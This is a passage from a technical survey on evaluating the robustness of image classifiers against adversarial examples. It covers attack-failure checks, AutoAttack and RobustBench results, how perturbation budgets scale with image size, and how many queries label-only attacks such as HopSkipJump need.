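- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A much larger budget does not bring more successes.

None of these results identifies the cause. Attack steps that are too short, as on the phishing network, can produce both the first result and the last. The unlimited budget is the clearest test, because it lets the attacker replace the image with one from another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, describes a failure of this kind. Even when they could change every pixel by its full range, three iterative attacks with cross-entropy never reduced the robust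 accuracy of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, to 0%, and one left it at 16%.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such suspicions into six automatic checks, each linked to a repair.

| Problem | What the tester measures | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Use BPDA or attack the logits |
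| Noisy loss | Loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient |
| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Stopped too early | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in loss | Use more steps or longer ones |
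| Wrong target | The altered image fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Attack every part of the defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Discarded success is a programming mistake in which an attack finds an adversarial example but does not return it. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It affected 33% of the samples in the original evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms images.

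They tested the checks on defences whose published evaluations were already known to be wrong. Defensive distillation trains a digit network to produce extremely confident outputs, and the original attack left it with 95% robust accuracy. The checks detected an unusable gradient, and an attack on the logits reduced robust accuracy to 1%. Under Auto-PGD, robust accuracy was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss, as expected from saturation.

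DLR can also fail. One defence, Deep Neural Rejection, classifies images with RBF support vector machines, which give low scores to anything unlike the training examples. All its logits can then be nearly equal, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss very small. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left this defence with 20% robust accuracy, but with cross-entropy it left only 2%. A loss that works well on standard networks may be a poor choice when the final layer is a shallow classifier.

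Pintor and colleagues also checked six more recent image defences and called all six evaluations unreliable, because attacks with unlimited budgets failed on between two and ten of ten images. These failures are a good reason to try other losses, but they do not show how much the published figures overstate robustness, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still search effectively within a budget of 8/255. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that clean results on all six checks do not prove that a model is robust, since the checks detect only known faults.

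The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, described earlier, measures whether the attack works, so evaluators don't have to guess what might be wrong with it. They rescale the retrained last layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because otherwise the modified network might not saturate where the original did. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

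One defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples for only 4% of images. A coding mistake let the network's normalisation layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, so the model changed while PGD was searching. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples for every image, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

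Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The test missed this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random guessing already found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the attack worked well. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with planted examples that are as hard to find as possible, then making them easier to find until the attack succeeds almost every time. The tester should then compare the attack with random sampling that uses about as many queries, and should not trust the attack unless it does much better.

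### Defences that a fixed suite misses

AutoAttack is public and its settings are fixed, so a developer can keep adjusting a defence until the suite fails to break it. The defence may also have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for this reason. Testers usually add an adaptive attack, which they design for one particular defence, taking all its components into account.

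RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks using AutoAttack. Its top CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. MeanSparse adds an operator to the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal values, and AutoAttack then gives 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. But an adaptive attack, Auto-PGD with BPDA, reduced the modified network to 73.10%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse raised another network from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack reduced it to 42.25%. These results remove the evidence that the operator makes networks more robust, but they don't prove that it makes them less robust, because the adaptive figures are also upper bounds and the differences from the original networks are small.

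RobustBench automatically warns when AutoAttack results may be unreliable, but it did not flag either MeanSparse entry. Pintor and colleagues describe one version of the warning, which appears when robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. If a defence weakens the gradients only a little, the gradient attacks can still be more effective than Square Attack's 5,000 random queries, and this warning would not appear.

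Adaptive attacks also have drawbacks. Two testers may design attacks of different strength, which makes their results hard to compare, and Pintor and colleagues note that deciding whether an attack is truly adaptive is mostly a matter of judgement. RobustBench therefore treats adaptive attacks as a complement to its standardised evaluation and accepts outside evaluations that use them. It also excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on the input, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

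Adaptive attacks can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One did well against attacks using gradients computed through the whole defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, and attacks using the true gradients remained the strongest or nearly the strongest. This is much better evidence of robustness than a high AutoAttack score alone. However, at the larger budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, which is a sign of some gradient masking.

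AutoAttack needs differentiable class scores, which some models do not produce. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studies one such model, a detector, and evaluates it with PGD combined with BPDA and EOT. On most measurements, the detector performed 5 to 10 points worse under this attack than under ordinary 20-step PGD.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2026

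AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it RobustBench's standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks. The suite also allows comparisons over time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation reached 59.53% robust accuracy, about 14 points below RobustBench's current leader.

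For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 robust models from four RobustBench tracks. The 98 in the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard is a better record of established methods than of the newest ones. Bunzel uses RobustBench's AutoAttack column and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. The best current estimate is in a separate RobustBench column, which lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has found.

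Researchers also shorten the suite to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. The shortened suite is acceptable for comparing models tested in the same way, but its results cannot be reliably ranked among RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entries, because the first two are only 0.61 points apart.

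## The same networks at several image sizes: how the perturbation budget must change

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries all classify images of 32×32 pixels. On a photograph of 224×224 pixels, an L∞ budget of 8/255 still lets the attacker change each value by up to eight grey levels, but there are 49 times as many values to change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how much this helps the attacker, then tested the answer on networks trained on the same images at several sizes.

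### First-order damage

For a small change δ, the loss rises by about ∇ₓL·δ. The attacker picks the δ that makes this product largest, which works as in the exact attacks on linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights. One formula covers every budget in an Lp norm:

largest rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.07 under L∞, 0.05 under L2 and 0.04 under L1.

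The formula is exact for the score of a linear model, but for a network it ignores the curvature of the loss. To see how much that matters, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that limit the gradient, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one grey level. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and the relationship was nearly the same for every training method. But on images enlarged to 256×256 pixels, the gradient at the unperturbed image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it. The formula is therefore better at predicting which networks are more vulnerable than at predicting how much damage an attack does.

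### One neuron with many inputs

Suppose a network is a single neuron connected to all d input values. Standard initialisation draws its weights at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which keeps the typical size of the output the same for any number of inputs. A typical weight therefore has size about 1/√d. An L∞ attack changes each input by ε in the direction that increases the output, so the d effects add up and move the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by only about ε.

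The table shows this for normally distributed weights, inputs with a mean square of 1, and ε = 0.03. The neuron's output has a typical size of 1 in every row.

| Inputs (d) | Effect of random changes of ±0.03 | Effect of the L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 3,072 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| 150,528 | 0.03 | 9.3 |

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, εmn, gives the change in a unit's activation when each input is perturbed by up to ε. The average weight magnitude m shrinks as the number of inputs n grows, so this change grows as √n rather than n.

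An L2 attack on the same neuron moves the output by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is about 1 for any d. A fixed L2 budget therefore does the same damage to large and small inputs. Whether larger images are more vulnerable depends on how the tester scales the budget, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

This rule keeps the typical change per value constant. For L2, it multiplies ε_∞ by √d, the conversion factor given earlier. Under this rule, the first-order damage grows as √d in all three norms.

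The rule also keeps the perturbation in proportion to the image. Resizing a natural image barely changes its average squared pixel value, so its L2 norm also grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues claim only that the rule gives the right order of magnitude, because the eye's sensitivity to a change also depends on how finely the change varies across the image.

### What the proof covers

In a network with several layers, an input value affects the output along many paths. Two fully connected hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ units give h₁h₂ paths from one input value to one output. The gradient of that output with respect to that input value is a sum over the paths whose ReLU units are all active, and each of these paths contributes the product of its weights.

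The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and each ReLU blocks a path about half the time. Up to a constant factor, each path then adds 1/(d·h₁·h₂) to the expected square of the gradient entry. Cross-terms between different paths average to zero because the weights are independent. Summing over the h₁h₂ paths cancels the hidden-layer sizes and gives 1/d, so a typical entry is again about 1/√d.

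Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, though they expect the principle to hold there too. The proof also assumes random weights, so it establishes the √d result only for untrained networks.

The prediction can fail after training. A similar theorem shows that average-pooling layers, which replace small groups of neighbouring values with their mean, should shrink the gradient. After training, networks with these layers were more robust than the alternatives, but their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation.

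### Trained networks at four sizes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying neighbouring pixels, to vary the size without changing the content. They trained a separate network for each size, all with eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. For the larger images, they spread out the points that each convolution reads so that it covered about the same part of the picture at every size.

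The number of input values, d, rose from 3,072 to 196,608, so √d rose eightfold. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. In networks trained without PGD, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images increased linearly with √d, and vulnerability increased with it. The theorem's prediction therefore still held after ordinary training in these networks.

The larger the budget of the PGD attack used in training, the more slowly vulnerability rose with image size, until, at large enough budgets, it stopped rising. Accuracy began to fall at a training budget of around 0.01% of the pixel range, roughly where the dependence on image size had nearly disappeared. Networks for all four sizes offered essentially the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, as if PGD training had made them shrink the images back to 32×32.

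Shrinking real photographs is a weaker defence. In a second experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, in 12 merged classes, from 256×256 pixels to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with image size, but PGD training achieved better trade-offs on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones.

The test attack in these experiments had a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a grey level and almost forty times smaller than 8/255. First-order formulas work best for such small changes. At 8/255, ordinary networks would probably fail on nearly every image at every size, which would hide the effect of size.

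Testers should also measure gradients on test images, because those gradients grew during training and still scaled as √d. Gradients on the training images shrank and became independent of image size, even without PGD.

### Whether the data are at fault

In the √d argument, adversarial examples come from the classifier's large gradients. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the geometry of the data instead in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, one network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were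 1.25 apart.

A random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions typically has a coordinate of only about 1/√n in any given direction. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere and all its errors lie in one cap around a pole. The cap must start about 2.33/√n from the equator, since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Most points lie near the equator, so the average distance to an error is about 0.10 at n = 500 and 0.01 at n = 50,000. Putting all the errors in one cap maximizes this average distance, so no other model with the same error rate can do better.

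This bound does not apply to a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained one on the same 50 million points, using a network with squared activations, which suit spheres. When they trained it on only a million distinct points, adversarial examples reappeared.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derive a bound that applies even to perfect classifiers. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

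1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest probability density of the class. (This form includes a later correction to the exponent.) If each of ten classes were spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U would be 10, and at ε = 1 the share would be at least 93% for any number of pixels. On a 224×224 colour image, an L2 change of 1 averages less than one grey level per value.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that real images are not spread out like this. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the correlation increases with resolution, so U becomes enormous and the bound no longer guarantees anything. They argue that extra resolution should make classification easier, so the problem must be in the classifiers.

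Shafahi and colleagues partly agree. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the L2 budget also grows by a factor of b. One half of the proof uses a classifier that first averages the b² pixels in each block. Averaging divides the largest possible L2 change by b, so the attacker has no more power than on the original digit.

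Their experiments fit the theorem. Networks for larger digits were far easier to fool after ordinary training, but after adversarial training the L2 distances doubled when the image width doubled, as the scaling rule prescribes. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern. Both groups' results therefore suggest that training causes the extra vulnerability on enlarged images.

The data may still explain differences between tasks. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Image size cannot explain this, so they attribute it to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 classes.

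### Photographs at four resolutions

A real high-resolution photograph contains detail that copying pixels does not add. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced large originals to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, for which the task was to name the generator. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

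For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest images. The table converts the results for one architecture, ResNet-50, on the food images into L2 distances, with the typical change per value, in grey levels, in brackets.

| Width | Values (d) | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.41 (0.94) | 1.97 (4.5) |
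| 128 | 49,152 | 0.49 (0.56) | 2.71 (3.1) |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.64 (0.37) | 4.12 (2.4) |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.91 (0.33) | 5.22 (1.9) |

Between the first and last rows, √d rises 6.25-fold. If vulnerability depended only on the change per value, the L2 distances would rise by the same factor. If the one-neuron argument held exactly, they would stay constant. They rose by factors of 2.2 and 2.6, so size had an effect here, but a smaller one than the factor of √d that the one-neuron argument predicts. The effect was stronger on the generator task, where the L2 distance for an undefended ResNet-50 fell by almost half. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues.

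The adversarially trained networks may look worse at large sizes partly because of the training settings. The training attack took up to 200 steps with α = 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual, the attack could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 2.0. That is 4.6 grey levels per value at a width of 64 but only 0.7 at a width of 400. The training settings cannot be the whole explanation, because the undefended networks show a similar trend.

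Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether image classes are spread out enough for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to apply. They fitted a box around the images of each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values. The bound can guarantee small adversarial examples only if λ is roughly 0.0003 or less. The average λ for the seed images was 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96. These estimates are probably too high, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but they would have to be thousands of times too high for the bound to give that guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

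Image size also affected robustness in most other experiments. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), ResNet-18 networks that told dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the photographs grew from 64 to 320 pixels wide, although the estimated number of independent directions in which the photographs varied hardly changed. Adding plain grey pixels to small images of clothing had a similar effect. However, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness under most attacks also fell when digits and small colour images were shrunk too far. Shrinking an image can remove detail that a network needs to classify it robustly.

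### The budgets that benchmarks use

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets its leaderboard's L∞ budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An L∞ budget of 0.3 is common for handwritten digits. The table gives the L2 budgets that match these under the scaling rule.

| Images | Values (d) | L2 match for 8/255 | Usual L∞ budget | L2 match for the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
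| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

In practice, the L∞ budget shrinks as images get larger, whereas the rule would keep it constant. It also doesn't shrink as 1/√d, which would keep the first-order damage constant. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, √d doubles and the budget falls almost tenfold, while from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, √d rises sevenfold and the budget only halves. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier research, which chose them so that the correct label would stay the same. A digit can change much more than a small photograph and still be recognizable.

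RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255, the L∞ budget, gives an L2 norm of 1.74, which is more than three times as large. Spread evenly, the L2 budget changes each value by only 2.3 grey levels, compared with 8 for the L∞ budget. A network's scores on the L2 and L∞ tracks therefore cannot show which type of perturbation it resists better.

Every change within an L∞ budget of ε is also within an L2 budget of ε√d, so true robust accuracy under the L2 budget can't be higher than under the L∞ budget. The L2 budget also allows concentrated changes that the L∞ budget forbids. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 1.74 is just enough to turn one black pixel white, and on ImageNet, 12.2 is enough for 49 pixels, the same share of the image.

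The extra budget that targeted attacks need also depends on image size. On the food images, the targeted attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed about 1.9 times the L2 distance of untargeted ones at a width of 64 and 1.6 times at 400. The ratio also fell with increasing size on the seed images, but not consistently on the generator task.

To allow the same change per value at another image size, a tester should keep the L∞ budget and multiply the L2 budget by the ratio of the widths. An L2 budget of 0.5 at 32×32 becomes 3.5 at 224×224. If the budget stays at 0.5, the average change allowed is only a third of a grey level per value. That may still be enough to fool an undefended network, but a failed attack would not show that the network resists changes as large as those in the original test. The L2 step size has to increase by the same factor, or PGD may stop well short of the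 new budget.

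## HopSkipJump from ten features to ImageNet: how many queries are enough

Label-only attacks also need more queries on larger inputs. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump has no access to gradients, so it estimates a direction from the labels of random nearby points, and it needs more of these points as the number of input values grows. A query limit that is more than enough for a ten-column table can therefore be far too low for a photograph.

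### One round of the attack

An untargeted attack starts by blending the original input x* with random noise until the model mislabels the result. A targeted attack starts from an example of the target class. HopSkipJump then repeats these steps, with t counting the rounds:

1. Search the line between the mislabelled point and x* by repeated halving, and stop at a mislabelled point xₜ just beyond the decision boundary.
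2. Query B random points (probes) at a small distance δ from xₜ, and combine their labels into an estimated direction v.
3. Move from xₜ along v by ξ = ‖xₜ − x*‖/√t. If the model labels the new point correctly, halve ξ until it does not.
4. Go back to step 1 from the new point.

The estimated direction is

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, φ_b is +1 if the model mislabels xₜ + δu_b and −1 if it does not, and φ̄ is the average of all the φ_b. Directions that lead to errors count in favour and the others count against. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when most probes land on the same side. The L2 attack moves along v itself, while the L∞ attack uses only the sign of each entry, as FGSM does.

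The probe distance δ is the current distance from x* divided by d, the number of input values. Long probes may reach places where the boundary has curved away, which biases the gradient estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that this bias stays bounded if δ shrinks as 1/d. But the binary search stops slightly off the boundary, and if the probes are too short to cross that gap, they all return the same label. A random probe of length δ moves only about δ/√d perpendicular to the boundary, so the gap must be no larger than about that. For L2, this takes about 5 halvings with ten features and 26 with a 224×224 colour image, so the binary search takes few queries at any input size.

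In a test on CIFAR-10, probes 10 or 100 times longer or shorter than Chen and colleagues' choice gave less accurate directions on average. Their rule for probe length had an extra factor of 10 in that test. Their step-size rule also beat fixed steps and other rates of decay. They prove that the attack converges with exact gradients if the steps shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The rule they use has q = 1/2, just outside that range. The proof guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be the nearest misclassified input.

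### How many probes a direction takes

We derive the results below for a flat boundary to show how dimension affects the estimate. Chen and colleagues do not report them.

Let n be the direction at right angles to the boundary. Each probe's label then depends only on the sign of u·n. After multiplication by its label, every probe contributes |u·n| along n, which averages about √(2/(πd)). The rest of the probe points in a random direction and has a length of nearly 1. Averaging B such remainders leaves noise with a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is therefore about

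cos θ ≈ √(k/(1 + k)), where k = 2B/(πd)

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means a useless one.

| Input values (d) | Cosine, 20 probes | Cosine, 100 probes | Probes for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 5 |
| 83 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 43 |
| 784 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 410 |
| 3,072 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1,600 |
| 150,528 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 79,000 |

Only the ratio B/d matters, so the number of probes (B) has to grow in proportion to the number of input values (d). Matching the 83-feature cosine of 0.36 on an ImageNet photograph would take about 36,000 probes per estimate. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) derive nearly the same result for orthogonal probes, and also get a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 probes at ImageNet size.

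Rajhans and Khawarev used 20 probes per estimate. On XGBoost with 10 features, HopSkipJump gave a Robustness Index of 0.516 and Square Attack gave 0.460. With 83 features, the indices were 0.894 and 0.438, so the gap between the attacks grew from 0.056 to 0.456. The number of features cannot fully explain the gap, because the two attacks differed by only 0.012 on a random forest with 48 features.

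Even a cosine of 0.02 can help early in the attack. Let a be the shortest distance from the original input to a flat boundary, D the current distance, and c the cosine of the estimate. If the rest of the estimate is random, a step of length ξ followed by a return to the boundary gives a new distance of about

D′ ≈ √(D² + ξ²) · a/(a + cξ)

With c = 0.02 and D = 50a, a full-length step (ξ = D) reduces the distance by 29%. At D = 5a, a full-length step would increase the distance by 29%, and a step of D/10 would reduce it by only 0.5%. A rough direction is enough to bring a distant point much closer, but the last part of the search needs short steps and accurate estimates. HopSkipJump's schedule suits this because its steps shrink as 1/√t while the number of probes per round grows as √t, starting at 100. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds, and 20,000 are enough for a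 little over forty.

### Distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with two earlier label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and Opt Attack. Boundary Attack takes a random walk along the boundary and keeps only the moves that leave the input mislabelled. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, call it the first prominent label-only attack. Opt Attack searches for the direction that minimises the distance to the boundary.

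The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset except ImageNet, which had 100. The table shows the median L2 distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The digit classifier was a small convolutional network, and the others were ResNets.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
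| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | Opt Attack | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt Attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | Opt Attack | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
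| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt Attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump found the smallest median on every task and at every budget. Its advantage over Boundary Attack almost disappeared on digits at 20,000 queries, so comparing the two only at that budget would not show how much faster HopSkipJump reached a low median.

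Stopping HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries instead of 20,000 would overstate the distance by 13% on digits and by about 60% in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test. On ImageNet, it would overstate the distance by a factor of 2.7 for untargeted attacks and 3.5 for targeted ones. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 25,000 queries per image and found that the ImageNet attacks had still not converged. They suggest that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary.

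On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to reach distances comparable to those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, its median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack had a mean distance of 0.96. Nearly all of the 10.95 therefore reflects the unfinished search rather than the network's robustness.

With enough queries, HopSkipJump is also a useful check for gradient masking. On a digit network protected by defensive distillation, it succeeded on 99% of images at an L∞ distance of 0.3, using 50,000 queries. On an adversarially trained digit network, it succeeded on 11.0%, compared with 7.4% for BIM, a white-box attack. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it can fail if a model rejects low-confidence inputs, because it depends on probing close to the decision boundary.

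### Probing fewer dimensions

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects on a smooth image network, so much of its gradient consists of broad, low-frequency patterns. An attacker can restrict the probes to these patterns and estimate a direction in far fewer dimensions.

Li and colleagues draw random strengths for the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction of the image, set the rest to zero, and convert the result back to pixels. This leaves 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions. *GSBAᴷ*, a score-based attack from 2025, uses the same reduction. Li and colleagues also tried enlarging small random images and combining the main patterns in gradients from five other networks.

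If the restricted space has n dimensions, they show that the cosine is about

cos θ ≈ c · ρ · √(B/n)

where ρ is the length of the part of the gradient inside the space, relative to the whole gradient, and c is a constant between 2/π and 1. A randomly chosen space brings no benefit, because ρ then shrinks to about √(n/d) and cancels the gain. Li and colleagues report ρ = 0.5 for a space with a sixteenth of the dimensions. By their formula, this doubles the cosine for 100 probes from 0.02 to 0.04, although their paper gives 0.06. Doubling it in the full space would take four times as many probes.

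Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, using a ResNet-18. An attack succeeded if the mean squared change was at most 0.001, which is an L2 distance of 12.3, or about eight grey levels per value. HopSkipJump succeeded on 16% of the pairs with 5,000 queries, 50% with 10,000 and 84% with 20,000. The low-frequency version succeeded on 42%, 76% and 96% with the same numbers of queries. When they lowered the limit to 0.0001, the success rates at 20,000 queries were 28% for HopSkipJump and 66% for the low-frequency version.

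Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, which accept only whole grey levels. When the current adversarial image is at a distance of 10 from the original, HopSkipJump's usual probe changes each value in a 224×224 colour image by about 0.00004 grey levels, so rounding would erase it. Li and colleagues therefore round each probe before sending it and use the rounded change in the gradient estimate. The probes must also be large enough to survive rounding.

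*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LGC, a more recent attack that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. LGC changes the compressed version and adds the resulting difference between reconstructions to the original image. The paper compares LGC with HopSkipJump and with CGBA, which combines low-frequency probes with a search along a semicircle. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, with 200 images for each ordinary network.

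| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 23.9 | 5.84 | 3.41 |
| | CGBA | 19.9 | 9.42 | 5.32 |
| | LGC | 4.54 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Vision transformer | HopSkipJump | 24.3 | 5.88 | 3.75 |
| | CGBA | 10.1 | 2.24 | 1.40 |
| | LGC | 8.85 | 3.45 | 2.88 |
| Adversarially trained vision transformer | HopSkipJump | 18.0 | 11.0 | 8.71 |
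| | CGBA | 4.25 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| | LGC | 2.64 | 1.81 | 1.66 |

The best attack depends on both the network and the query budget. On the ordinary transformer, LGC was ahead at 1,000 queries, but CGBA led by 2,500. An attack that searches a restricted space can make fast early progress, then stall if the nearest misclassified inputs lie outside that space. On ResNet-50, CGBA's low-frequency search fell behind HopSkipJump's unrestricted search.

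A tester who used only HopSkipJump would also have overestimated how much adversarial training protected the typical image. At 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 3.75 on the ordinary transformer and 8.71 on the adversarially trained one, while CGBA's was about 1.4 on both. HopSkipJump therefore overstated the median distance on the adversarially trained model more than sixfold. The training did protect some images, because CGBA's mean distance doubled from 1.71 to 3.44.

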